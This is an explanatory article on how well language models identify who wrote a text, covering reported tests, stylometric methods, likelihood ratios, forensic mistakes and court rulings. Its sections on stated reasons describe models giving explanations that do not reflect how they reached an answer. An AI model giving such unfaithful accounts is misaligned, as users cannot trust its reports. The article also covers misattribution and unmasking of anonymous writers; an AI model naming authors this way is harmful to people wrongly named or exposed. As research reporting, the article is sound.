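# When language models say who wrote a text: accuracy, reputational harm, law and how assistants should answer

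## What happens when someone asks a language model who wrote a text?

Authorship attribution means working out who wrote a text, either from the text itself or by comparing it with other writing. Literary scholars and forensic linguists have done this for a long time, and large language models now let anyone try it. When someone pastes a text into an assistant such as Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini and asks who wrote it, the reply often contains a real person's name. That name can tie someone to words they never wrote or, if it is correct, expose a writer who chose to stay anonymous.

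In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper described a small test from April 2026. When a new model comes out, Piper pastes in unpublished drafts and asks who wrote them. Piper wrote in a post of April 17, which SFist (2026) reproduced, that earlier models "generally give flattering wrong answers". The April test used 125 words from the start of a column about watching other countries' political television. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, named Piper as the most likely author. ChatGPT named Matthew Yglesias and Gemini named Scott Alexander, both widely read writers on politics and ideas.

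Piper then moved further away from her usual subjects:

| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political column, 125 words | Piper | Matthew Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | no answer reported |
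| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | no answer reported |

Every wrong name in the table belongs to a real writer who had nothing to do with the text. Some of the right answers are also less impressive than others. The college essay is about competitive policy debate, which Piper has written about in public, and Piper concedes that Claude could have used the topic as a clue.

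The assistant probably didn't take the name from Piper's account. Piper had memory switched off and used incognito mode, and the answer was the same on a friend's computer and through the API, the interface that programmers use. It is still reasonable to worry that account information affects the answer. A reader who repeated the test at first got Alexander and Yglesias, then noticed that the account's saved preferences contained a list of writers. After the reader deleted the list, the answer was Piper over and over. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, saw something worse in an early run, when a coding tool built on Claude quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text by that person. They ran almost all their later tests through an API for this reason.

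Other writers soon reported being identified too. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Opus 4.7 named from 1,441 words of an abandoned romance novel, 1,132 words of science fiction and as few as 124 words of a eulogy. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) reports that he was identified despite being, by his own account, one of the most minor personalities on the internet. But in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills reports that Claude could not identify the author from a whole recent blog post, even with the blog's title accidentally left in. Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* calls the reported cases "anecdata". That seems right, since people have more reason to post about a correct identification than a failed one. Later in the year, Desai and colleagues found that accuracy ranged from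 almost zero for people with little public writing to well over half for prolific writers.

### What the model has to go on

With no search tool and no list of candidates, a model can use only the text, the rest of the conversation, and its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. It may have memorised some passages word for word, but it can't look up Piper's columns to compare them with the draft.

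*Truesight*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains how a language model can learn to guess authors without being trained to name them. Models are trained to predict the next word, and who is writing is a strong clue to what that word will be. An economist and a high-school student, for example, finish the same sentence differently. So a model gets better at prediction by learning what distinguishes one writer from another, such as favourite subjects, opinions, the people they cite, spelling and sentence rhythm.

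The sociologist Mark Carrigan published one such answer in full in *Ask an LLM*. He gave Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, a page of an unpublished draft. The reply listed several clues: a citation of the theorist Margaret Archer and use of her terminology, an interest in how AI changes everyday life, British spellings such as "repressurise", and the habit of opening with a personal scene before turning to theory. The model's best guess was Carrigan, and its fallback was someone else in British sociology with ties to the same school of thought. A well-read colleague might have reasoned the same way. Most of these clues concern the page's subject and citations, and only a couple concern how it is written.

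Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 varying amounts of information about 34 recent papers on language processing. When given five topic keywords and asked to name two researchers who work on the problem, the model named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. It did so 53% of the time from the title and abstract, and 76% of the time from the full text, where it was instead asked who wrote the paper. So knowing who works on a topic is rarely enough to identify an author. The full-text result doesn't isolate the effect of style, because a full paper also contains methods, references and arguments.

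In a second experiment, the same team had Gemini 4 Argon reword texts to hide the author's style while keeping the content, then asked two models to name the authors again. For peer reviews that had never been public, accuracy dropped from about 41% to about 15%. For papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy dropped only from 35% to 31%. Wording seems to matter a great deal in reviews but little in papers, where the research itself helps identify the authors. Reviewers also sometimes reveal who they are by citing their own work. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of the published reviews with such a citation, against 17% of the others, but only 106 of the 1,559 reviews had one.

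All of this assumes that the model was trained on the person's writing. Developers don't release their training data, so Desai and colleagues estimated this indirectly by giving a model only a name or username and asking it to rate, from 0 to 3, how familiar it was with that person. This familiarity rating predicted success better than how often a Reddit user posts or how many papers a reviewer has published. On a large set of confidential conference reviews, Fable 5.2 identified none of the reviewers it had rated 0 and correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by those it had rated 3.

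Mills has another explanation for Piper's results. Piper is famous within a particular niche of online writing and typifies its style, so a model that could detect only the niche would name her anyway. Claude did name Piper when given a private message written by one of her friends. A reader of Piper's article suggested that her name is also a good guess because she is known for playing this guessing game with new models. Neither explanation accounts for every result, because models also identify Reddit users who aren't famous. Both could still inflate the hit rate for a well-known writer, and the same tendency would lead models to attribute other people's texts to that writer.

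### Several tasks behind one question

People use the words "who wrote this?" for at least four tasks, and evidence that settles one of them may be useless for another.

Sometimes the text has a known author and the person asking has lost track of the source, as with a paragraph that circulates online without a name. A good answer then relies on the published original and hardly at all on style. A model with web search can look for the original, and a model without search may have memorised the passage. In either case, the user can check the answer against the book or page.

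Piper tested a different task, guessing the author of a text that no public source connects to anyone. It was also an open-set problem, meaning that the author could be anybody. In a closed set, the true author is certain to be among the listed candidates. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (2026) uses a similar list, matching anonymous peer reviews against pools of thousands of other reviews to find those by the same author. A list makes the problem easier, but if the real author is missing from it, a method that has to pick someone will pick the wrong person. A good open-set answer relies on features that few other people share, and it has to allow for an author who never appeared in the training data. Models that can search the web have another method available. *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (Schneier, 2026) quotes researchers whose system infers from a handful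 of comments where a person lives, what they do and what interests them, and then searches for someone who fits. This method relies more on personal details than on writing style, and a person can retrace its steps.

An employer or a teacher often has a suspect already. Deciding whether one particular person wrote a text is called authorship verification. Specialists distinguish it from identifying the author among many candidates, and Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) built a benchmark with separate tests for the two. According to *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* (2025), the standard approach is to treat verification as a question of similarity between texts. A good answer therefore needs samples of the suspect's known writing, preferably of the same kind as the disputed text, and some idea of how similar two unrelated people's writing tends to be. Stylometry,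 the measurement of writing style, provides methods for this comparison. If someone pastes only an anonymous complaint into a chatbot and asks whether a colleague wrote it, they have supplied nothing to compare it with, so the answer has no basis unless the colleague has published a good deal.

The last task is to tell whether a person or an AI wrote the text. A good answer relies on differences between human and machine prose and on a known rate of false alarms. The question may also need to be split, as Desai and colleagues do by asking separately who had the ideas and who wrote the sentences. Models can fail at this task even with their own writing. In pilot tests reported in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own short German chat messages as AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Laubrock's main experiments used open-weight models, which anyone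 can download and inspect. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal states separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not. The newest commercial models did far better at this task in Desai and colleagues' tests, so these failures may not apply to them.

Three terms describe answers that can do damage. Misattribution is naming the wrong person as the author of an existing text, as ChatGPT did with Yglesias. Unmasking is correctly naming a writer who chose to be anonymous or use a pseudonym. Piper's test was not unmasking, because she asked about her own drafts, but giving a stranger the same answer about an unsigned post would be. Fabricated credit is assigning a real person a quotation, paper or other work that does not exist. *Show Us the Prompts* (Boudry, 2026) describes a university rector's speech that included a line about dogma and progress that ChatGPT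 had falsely attributed to Albert Einstein. A model can also abstain, declining to name anyone because of doubt or concern for the person. Whether a user can act on the names a model gives depends partly on its calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

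Assistants usually give reasons for the name they offer, which makes it more persuasive. Piper found many of these reasons to be nonsense. Claude supported its answer on the film review by claiming that effective altruists, members of a charitable movement that Piper has ties to, famously love the film, the 1942 comedy *To Be or Not to Be*. Piper doubts that they do. ChatGPT claimed that the college essay was clearly by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy for a living. Piper concluded that the models pick up tics in the prose that nobody notices, choose a name, and then make up an explanation.

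This is an inference from bad answers, and Piper offers no proof of it. A reason a model gives can be factually wrong and still have influenced its answer. If training had left Claude with a mistaken association between effective altruists and that film, the association could have pushed the answer towards Piper. A true reason may also have played no part. Desai and colleagues had a model with web search check 5,414 factual claims from explanations of guesses about reviewers' identities, and it found support for 95.9% of them. Newer models evidently get their facts right more often than the ones Piper laughed at. But even when a reviewer did write the cited paper, the citation may not be what led the model to that reviewer.

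Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes this from plausibility, because a fluent, convincing explanation can still leave out the computations that mattered. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives direct evidence of this gap in arithmetic, a simpler task than identifying an author. Researchers looked inside a small Claude model as it added 36 and 59, and found that one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. This is probably because the model learned to explain arithmetic from human explanations but had to find its own way of doing it.

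Models have some access to their own workings. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. One of Lindsey's criteria for a genuine self-report is grounding, which means that the report would have changed if the internal state had been different. Nobody has shown that the reasons a model gives when it names an author meet this criterion.

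Researchers can test a model's stated reason without examining its internals by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. Desai and colleagues did this for the task of judging whether a text is human or AI. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Opus 5.5 argued from a date in the text that it must be older than language models. The team then took 190 documents containing dates and replaced every year with 2026. At most four of Opus 5.5's 190 verdicts changed on either the ideas or the prose, no more than when the team ran the same prompt twice. The dates therefore rarely determined its verdicts. The same edit changed 29 of the verdicts about ideas from the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to "AI", which suggests that this model did rely on the dates.

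In the same study, having GPT-6.1 Sol write out its observations improved its accuracy by more than ten points on one type of text. Correct guesses about conference reviewers also tended to come with specific evidence, such as references to earlier work, and wrong ones with remarks about the review's layout. A vague explanation is therefore a warning sign, but a specific one gives the reader something to check, such as whether the named person wrote the cited paper or uses the spelling it points to. For forensic work, *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification* sets a stricter requirement, that the explanation accurately represent the reasoning behind the result. There is no guarantee that a chatbot's list of clues does this.

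## How strong is writing style as evidence of authorship?

Writing style is good evidence for choosing between a few likely authors when there is plenty of text by each. It is much weaker when the text is short or the author could be anybody. Stylometry researchers have measured this difference on thousands of texts of known authorship, so their results offer a standard for judging a chatbot's guess.

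### Counting common words

Stylometry relies on small choices that people make consistently. In *Rowling and "Galbraith"*, the computer scientist Patrick Juola gives the example of a salad fork, which may lie "to", "on" or "at" the left of the plate. Juola knows of no social or mental difference that explains which word a person picks, but people tend to keep using the same one. Grammatical words like these, called function words, are useful because everyone uses them constantly, whatever the subject, and few writers notice how often.

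An older, cruder measure is average word length, which the logician Augustus de Morgan proposed in the mid-19th century as a way to settle authorship disputes. According to Juola, it works badly because most people are close to average and because the same person uses longer words in a scientific article than in a letter to a cousin.

One of the best-known modern methods is Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002. It has three steps:

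1. Choose a set of very common words and count how often each occurs per 1,000 words in every text.
2. Standardise the counts. For each word, subtract the average rate across the comparison texts and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rate varies between texts. The result is a z-score.
3. For each word, take the difference between the disputed text's z-score and the candidate's, ignore the sign, and average these differences over all the words.

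As a formula, for a disputed text $D$, a candidate $C$ and $n$ words:

$$\Delta(D,C)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i(D)-z_i(C)\right|,\qquad z_i(X)=\frac{f_i(X)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $f_i(X)$ is the rate of word $i$ in text $X$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the average and standard deviation of that word's rate. The table below gives an invented example with four words. Rates are per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets.

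| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Writer A | Writer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 68 (1.0) | 64 (0.5) | 52 (−1.0) |
| of | 30 | 4 | 26 (−1.0) | 28 (−0.5) | 36 (1.5) |
| by | 6 | 2 | 9 (1.5) | 6 (0.0) | 5 (−0.5) |
| to | 28 | 4 | 30 (0.5) | 32 (1.0) | 30 (0.5) |
| **Delta** | | | | **0.75** | **1.63** |

For writer A the four differences are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which average 0.75. The second step, standardising, stops "the" from outweighing the other words just because it is so common. As a result, a gap of three uses of "by" counts for more than a gap of four uses of "the".

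Writer A is closer, but one of the two would be closer even if neither wrote the text. Real analyses use a hundred words or more, which makes the ranking steadier but doesn't remove this problem.

### Two famous closed-set cases

Historians disagreed about whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote twelve of the Federalist Papers, essays from 1787 and 1788 that argued for adopting the US Constitution. In a study published in 1964, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace compared the two men's word choices. Hamilton used only "while" and Madison only "whilst". Both used "by", but Madison used it about twice as often. Mosteller and Wallace looked at about thirty words in all, as Juola notes in Scientific American, and attributed all twelve essays to Madison.

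This was close to an ideal problem because there were only two serious candidates, and both had left many essays of the same kind, on the same subject and from the same years. Historical evidence had already narrowed the field to two, so word counts only had to show which man's habits fitted better. Later methods also do well under such conditions. Selznick (2025), in *Forensic Linguistics*, describes a comparison of 39 tests in which a weighted combination chose correctly between two authors up to 97% of the time when the samples were long enough.

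Juola's best-known case began in 2013, when an anonymous source told the *Sunday Times* that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by the unknown "Robert Galbraith". The newspaper asked Juola to check. He split the novel into 11 sections and compared each with one novel each by Rowling, Ruth Rendell, P. D. James and Val McDermid. The table shows how many sections came closest to each writer.

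| Feature | Rowling | McDermid | James or Rendell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of word lengths | 6 | 0 | 5 (all James) |
| The 100 most common words | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sequences of four characters | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pairs of adjacent words | 9 | 2 | 0 |

If Juola had used only sequences of four characters, he would have picked McDermid. Rowling stood out because she was the only writer to come first or second on every test. Juola estimated that a randomly chosen author would have an even chance of landing in the top half on each test, and so a one in 16 chance of doing so on all four. He admitted that this assumes the tests are independent. They probably aren't, because all four measure the same pages and common words also appear in the word pairs, so the chance of a coincidence is likely to be higher than one in 16.

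A very poor match could have effectively ruled Rowling out and discredited the tip, but a good match couldn't prove that she wrote the book, because an imitator or a writer outside the four tested could also have produced one. Juola called the result "suggestive". The newspaper settled the matter by asking Rowling's agent, and Rowling confirmed within a day that she was the author.

### When the author could be anyone

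A method for open sets must be able to reject every candidate. In 2014 Moshe Koppel and Yaron Winter published one called the impostors method. An analyst collects known writing by the suspect and comparable texts by other people, the impostors. A program then repeatedly picks a random set of stylistic features and checks whether the suspect's writing is closer to the disputed text on those features than any impostor's. The score is the share of rounds in which the suspect's writing is closest. If the score falls below some threshold, the analyst concludes that the suspect probably isn't the author.

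Using random selections means that a suspect can't win because of one odd habit. But the result depends on the choice of impostors. If the suspect and the real author are both British and all the impostors are American, the suspect may win most rounds just by writing British English. The score also isn't a probability. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) point out in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* that analysts have to convert it before it can express how strong the evidence is.

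### The likelihood ratio and the base rate

Forensic scientists express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect wrote the text than if someone else did:

$$\text{likelihood ratio}=\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{suspect wrote it})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{someone else wrote it})}$$

The numerator of the likelihood ratio measures how similar the texts are, and the denominator measures how common that similarity is. Suppose an anonymous letter contains "whilst" and the suspect always uses this word. If one in a hundred other people also uses it, the ratio is 100. If half of them do, it is only 2. A list of similarities therefore can't show how strong the evidence is without information about how common they are.

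The ratio still isn't the probability that the suspect wrote the letter. For that, one also needs the base rate, meaning how probable the claim was before anyone looked at the style. Bayes' theorem combines the two, using odds:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\text{likelihood ratio}$$

If an unsigned letter must have come from someone in an office of 200 people, the odds that any one employee wrote it are 1 to 199 with no other information. If a style comparison then gives a likelihood ratio of 100 for one suspect, the odds become 100 to 199, a probability of 100/299, or about 33%. The suspect is now far more likely than any particular colleague to have written the letter, but probably didn't. If one person in a hundred would match by chance, about two of the 199 colleagues would also match.

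Now suppose there is also an even chance that an outsider wrote the letter. The suspect's starting probability falls from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400, and the odds after the comparison are 100 to 399. That gives about 20%, assuming that outsiders match as rarely as colleagues do. The same ratio can support very different conclusions:

| Situation before the style comparison | Starting probability | Probability after a ratio of 100 |
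|---|---|---|
| Two equally likely authors | 50% | 99% |
| One of 200 employees | 0.5% | 33% |
| One of 200 employees, with an even chance of an outsider | 0.25% | 20% |
| One of 10,000 possible authors | 0.01% | 1% |

Reading a likelihood ratio of 100 as 99% certainty is the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the chance that an innocent person would match, which is 1%, with the chance that a person who matches is innocent. The 99% figure is right only if the suspect had a 50% chance of being the author before the style comparison.

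This also shows how much the tip mattered in the Rowling case. Juola's one chance in 16 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of at most 16. If the tip had already made it 50% likely that Rowling wrote the book, this evidence would have raised the probability to at most 94%. If she had been one of a thousand equally likely novelists, the probability would have stayed below 2%.

A chatbot's stated confidence is hard to use for the same reason. If it gives a 90% probability that a colleague wrote the letter, that figure combines the evidence of style with a starting probability that the user can't see. That starting probability may not account for the fact that the office has 200 people, or that one of them had already threatened to complain.

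### How large are the ratios in practice?

Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, tested a set of methods on two posts of about 1,000 characters from each of 2,287 bloggers. Their best system combined counts of character pairs, comma habits and choice of script with numerical representations of the text from two language models. For pairs of posts by the same person, the typical likelihood ratio was about 77 (an average on a logarithmic scale). In the office of 200, that ratio would give a probability of 28%.

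For some pairs of texts, the ratio favoured the wrong answer. In the worst case involving two different people, it was about 65 to 1 in favour of a single author, nearly as high as for a typical true match. For another pair, written by one person, it was about 250 to 1 against a single author. If the system had to answer yes or no, with a threshold that made both kinds of error equally common, it would be wrong about 9% of the time. One correct match got a ratio of about 1 followed by 28 zeros. The researchers call this implausibly large, higher than is typical for DNA, and take it as a sign that the system is unstable.

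Barlow and colleagues found that inflated ratios are a general problem. They used a method called LambdaG, which first hides the topic of a text by replacing most content words with their parts of speech. "The cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". The program then compares how predictable each remaining word is under a model of the suspect's grammar and under models built from other people's writing, and adds up the results. The scores are inflated because the program counts every repetition of a habit as fresh evidence. A score of 4 means that the evidence is 10,000 times more probable if the suspect is the author, yet many raw scores fell between 50 and 100.

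Analysts correct for this by calibration. They run the method on pairs of texts whose authors they know, then rescale the scores to match how often the two authors really were the same. The usual measure of the result is a cost that approaches 0 for a system that is nearly always right and gives strong ratios. A cost of 1 means that the system is uninformative, and anything above 1 means that it misleads. LambdaG's raw scores cost more than 1 on all twelve collections in an earlier test. After standard calibration, Barlow and colleagues got these results, among others:

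| Type of text | Cost (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Chat logs | 0.22 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.30 |
| Blog posts | 0.41 |
| Enron emails | 0.52 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.71 |
| Newspaper articles | 0.81 |
| Academic papers | 0.89 |

Grammar alone is almost useless for attributing academic papers, at least with this method. That fits Desai and colleagues' experiment, in which rewording papers had a small effect.

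### What weakens the evidence

Style is much stronger evidence when the texts are long. When Barlow and colleagues had only 100 words each of disputed and known text messages, the cost was above 0.9 whichever correction they used. With about 9,500 words of email on each side, it was 0.05 or less. Juola likewise says that tweets are hard to attribute because there isn't enough data. Piper's 125-word column isn't quite a counterexample, because only the disputed text was short, and Claude had probably seen a great deal of her published writing in training.

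A change of genre or audience can be just as damaging to stylistic evidence. Grieve (2023), in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, argues that stylometry picks up differences of register, the kind of language people use for a particular situation and purpose. Grieve accepts that, given enough data, analysts can generally use counts of function words to distinguish between a small group of authors, but says there has been no agreed explanation of why this works. If register is the explanation, comparing a threatening letter with someone's work emails is risky, because the differences may come from the situation rather than the author. Similarities between two people who write in the same job may also come from the situation.

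The use of function words can also vary with genre. *Progress Through Regression. Modeling Style across Genre in French Classical Theater* compares the brothers Pierre and Thomas Corneille, who both wrote tragedies and comedies. Some very common words vary with genre in Thomas's plays but not in Pierre's, so an analyst can't make a list of words that genre doesn't affect in any writer's work. Ghatpande and colleagues expect that real cases will unavoidably involve comparing different kinds of text, such as an email and a social media post, and that this will make results worse.

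Imitators can exploit the habits that analysts look for. Barlow and colleagues describe the British case of Jamie Starbuck, who wrote messages in the name of his wife, Debbie. He had noticed that she used a lot of semicolons, and he used even more. If a program treated each semicolon as new evidence that Debbie was the author, every one he added would make the forgery look more genuine.

Editors can erase a writer's habits or introduce new ones. In 1901 a scholar tried to distinguish the playwrights John Fletcher and Philip Massinger by Fletcher's preference for "'em" over "them", but the scholar's edition of Massinger was useless for this because its editor had changed every "'em" to "them". AI rewriting now does something similar on a much larger scale, as Desai and colleagues' reworded peer reviews showed. A poor match after AI editing is therefore weak evidence that the suspect didn't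 write the original. AI rewriting could also make different people's prose more alike, so a good match may reflect a tool that the suspect and the actual writer both used.

### Donald Foster's mistakes

The hardest error to spot is leaving the true author out of the list of candidates. Donald Foster, an English professor at Vassar College, came across "A Funeral Elegy", a 1612 poem by an unidentified "W.S.", and thought the author could be William Shakespeare. Two experts advised Oxford University Press against publishing his book arguing this, because evidence from the text alone wasn't enough, and another press published it in 1989. By 1995 Foster was publicly claiming the poem for Shakespeare, citing a computer database of word choices. Some editions of Shakespeare's complete works then included the poem.

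In 2002 the scholar Gilles Monsarrat argued that the real author of the Elegy was John Ford, a younger playwright. Foster conceded that Monsarrat had the better case, and said he had wrongly dismissed Ford without studying his work closely enough. Foster's comparison could show that the poem resembled Shakespeare's work, but the strength of that evidence depended on how closely the poem also resembled the work of other possible authors, which a larger database of Shakespeare would not have shown.

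Foster's other well-known error concerned the murder of JonBenét Ramsey, a six-year-old girl killed in Boulder, Colorado, in 1996. The killer or an accomplice apparently left a ransom note. In 1997 Foster wrote to her mother, Patsy, that he knew she was innocent, "absolutely and unequivocally". In 1998 he told the Boulder authorities that only Patsy could have written the note. He had also staked his reputation on the claim that an internet commentator was secretly JonBenét's half-brother. When the letter came to light, it destroyed Foster's value as a witness. The district attorney cleared the family in 2008.

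A detective on the case had credited Foster with 152 correct identifications and no mistakes. At that time, Foster still stood by his attribution of the Elegy. A run of apparent successes gives an error rate only if someone can check the answers, and in many authorship cases nobody can. Foster later wrote about the 2001 anthrax letters, and the scientist Steven Hatfill sued as a result.

Foster was certain of opposite conclusions about the same note, which also shows why an analyst's expectations matter. In *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, Grant (2022) identifies three major changes in forensic science: recognising that case information can bias the analyst, requiring studies to validate methods, and changing the logic of identification evidence. Grant wants researchers to validate whole procedures for handling the questions a case raises. An analyst who must follow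 a fixed procedure has less room to adjust the method after forming a view.

### How courts treat it

In US federal courts, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, judges have considered whether the expert's method has been tested and peer reviewed, how often it is wrong, what standards govern its use, and whether other scientists accept it. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's duty to check reliability to non-scientific experts, but let judges choose which of these questions fit the case. A 2023 amendment to the federal evidence rules makes clear that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements. Some states still use an older test based only on whether scientists accept the method.

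In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), Judge Bassler applied the *Daubert* test to style evidence. Prosecutors accused Roy Van Wyk of sending threatening letters and called FBI agent James Fitzgerald, who had worked on the Unabomber case, as a witness. Fitzgerald had read 22 letters and colour-coded their punctuation and spelling, threats, interesting phrases and confusions such as "there" for "their". Two other law enforcement officers had reviewed his results, but nobody outside the FBI had. Bassler found that the method had no known error rate, no agreed amount of text needed for a conclusion and no meaningful peer review.

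Judge Bassler let Fitzgerald point out similarities between the letters and Van Wyk's known writing, and say how often he had seen a particular habit. Fitzgerald could not tell the jury that Van Wyk was the author, because Bassler thought an FBI expert's opinion would seem more objective than the method justified. Bassler also barred Fitzgerald from using Van Wyk's personal history. Fitzgerald was in effect arguing that Van Wyk wrote the letters because he was the aggressor, when the letters were supposed to help show whether he was. In likelihood-ratio terms, that history belongs in the odds before the comparison. The jury had already heard it, and might have counted it twice if it had also shaped Fitzgerald's comparison.

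Ten years later, Fitzgerald's analysis came before a court in Utah. In *United States v. Zajac*, Waddoups (2010) also granted only part of the defence's motion to exclude it. Selznick's survey of reported decisions up to 2022 shows no settled practice. An Illinois court let the prosecution's linguist describe similarities and a second linguist describe differences, without conclusions about who the author was. In *Kleiman v. Wright* (2020), a federal court in Florida let a linguist say that the disputed and known documents probably had the same author. Courts in two California cases accepted testimony that someone had not, or probably had not, written a text. Selznick proposes that judges apply the full *Daubert* list to computational methods and a more flexible test to linguists who rely on training and close reading.

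Many forensic scientists also think an expert should not name the author, but for a different reason. Ghatpande and colleagues explain that the probability of authorship depends on all the other evidence, which is for the judge or jury to weigh. The expert should report only how strong the linguistic evidence is, as a likelihood ratio. The Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes and the Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales all support this approach to forensic evidence. A likelihood ratio would also give jurors a measure of how much the similarities prove. Under the *Van Wyk* ruling, they hear a list of similarities and have to guess, with only the expert's memory of how common each one is.

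A ratio is only as reliable as the data behind it, though. For a threatening letter, an analyst may struggle to find enough threats by other people to calibrate the method, and the opposing expert can challenge every choice of comparison text. When Barlow and colleagues calibrated on only 40 or 60 pairs, the resulting ratios were sometimes worse than having no ratio at all. They propose a simple alternative, which multiplies LambdaG's raw score by the share of words that occur only once in the disputed text. It needs no separate calibration set and beat standard calibration in about 45% of tests. So far they have tested it only on English and can't fully explain why it works so well, and an expert would still have to validate it for each new case.

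## How often do current models name the right author, and does their confidence show when they are wrong?

Claude Fable 5.2 did best of the six models that Desai and colleagues asked to name authors in autumn 2026. It named the right person between 21% and 56% of the time, depending on the kind of text, and most of its other answers named somebody else. Its stated confidence was usually low when it was wrong. Low confidence was a much less reliable sign of error in the other companies' models, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's confidence gave almost no indication of when it was wrong.

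### How the test worked

A model may name the right author only because its training data included the text with the author's name. To rule this out, Desai and colleagues collected 18,677 texts that either had never been public or were newer than the models' main training data.

Most of the texts are reviews for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Its 3,342 reviewers wrote 15,136 reviews, and neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names ever became public. Hal Daumé III, one of the study's authors, had access to the reviews as a former programme co-chair and ran all the tests on them himself. Six researchers contributed another 398 reviews from their own files. The remaining texts appeared online after 22 September 2026: 1,559 reviews from journals that publish them, 120 papers on language processing, 206 stories and novel excerpts, and 1,258 Reddit comments of at least 200 words.

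Each query contained one text, and the models had no web search, list of candidate authors or writing samples to compare it with. The researchers removed bylines, biographies and other direct clues, but left in references to the author's own work. They asked the models for reasons and a confidence between 0 and 1, and told them to give a best answer even when unsure, so some of the wrong names are guesses that a model might not have offered otherwise.

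The table shows how often each model named the right author.

| Kind of text | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews from six researchers | 398 | 56% | 41% | 40% | 41% | 9% | 3% |
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55% | 49% | not tested | 38% | 22% | 5% |
| Papers | 120 | 46% | 35% | 32% | 32% | 23% | 8% |
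| Stories | 206 | 32% | 20% | 20% | 19% | 23% | 2% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31% | 17% | 12% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21% | 15% | 19% | 17% | 13% | 6% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. For a paper, naming any co-author counts as correct, while a Reddit answer has to give the exact username. For the ICML reviews, Daumé accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. Requiring an exact match lowers Fable 5.2's score from 55% to 50%.

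Accuracy is lowest on published journal reviews, partly because the models almost never named the reviewer when an AI-text detector had labelled the review as AI-written, as it did for about half of them. With the labelled reviews excluded, Fable 5.2's accuracy is 39%. It reached 78% on reviews from the *Nature* family of journals, whose reviewers tend to be prominent experts.

The percentages are also per text, not per person, which raises the models' scores on Reddit, where the most active users are easier to identify and contributed more comments. If every user counts equally, Fable 5.2's accuracy there falls from 31% to 24%.

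Fable 5.2 came out about ten days after the researchers finished collecting the public texts. Its main training data end in June 2026, but developers can add newer material in later stages of training, so it could have been trained on some of these texts. Opus 5.5 came out before any of the texts appeared, and it still named the user behind 17% of the Reddit comments and an author of 35% of the papers. OpenAI's results may understate what its models can do, because the team didn't ask the more expensive GPT-6 Astra to name people.

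### Which authors a model can identify

Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the right author for 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, though each group had only about 30 stories. Among the private reviews, it identified the writer of 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, which are much shorter. Only two of the six researchers wrote meta-reviews, so length may not fully explain the difference.

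Reviewers who cite their own work reveal their identity, but this explains only part of the results. Based on the study's figures, the 7% of published reviews with such a citation supplied about a quarter of Fable 5.2's correct answers on that set. The ethics approval for the ICML reviews didn't cover checking for self-citations, so the 55% figure includes an unknown number of reviews in which the reviewer cited their own paper.

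Knowing a paper's subject helps a model identify its author much more than its reviewer. Opus 5.5 could often guess who had written a paper from its title and abstract, but when asked who had reviewed a paper, it was right 2% of the time with the same information. It was right 28% of the time when given the review itself. Many people are qualified to review any given paper, so the model needs something from the review to pick one out.

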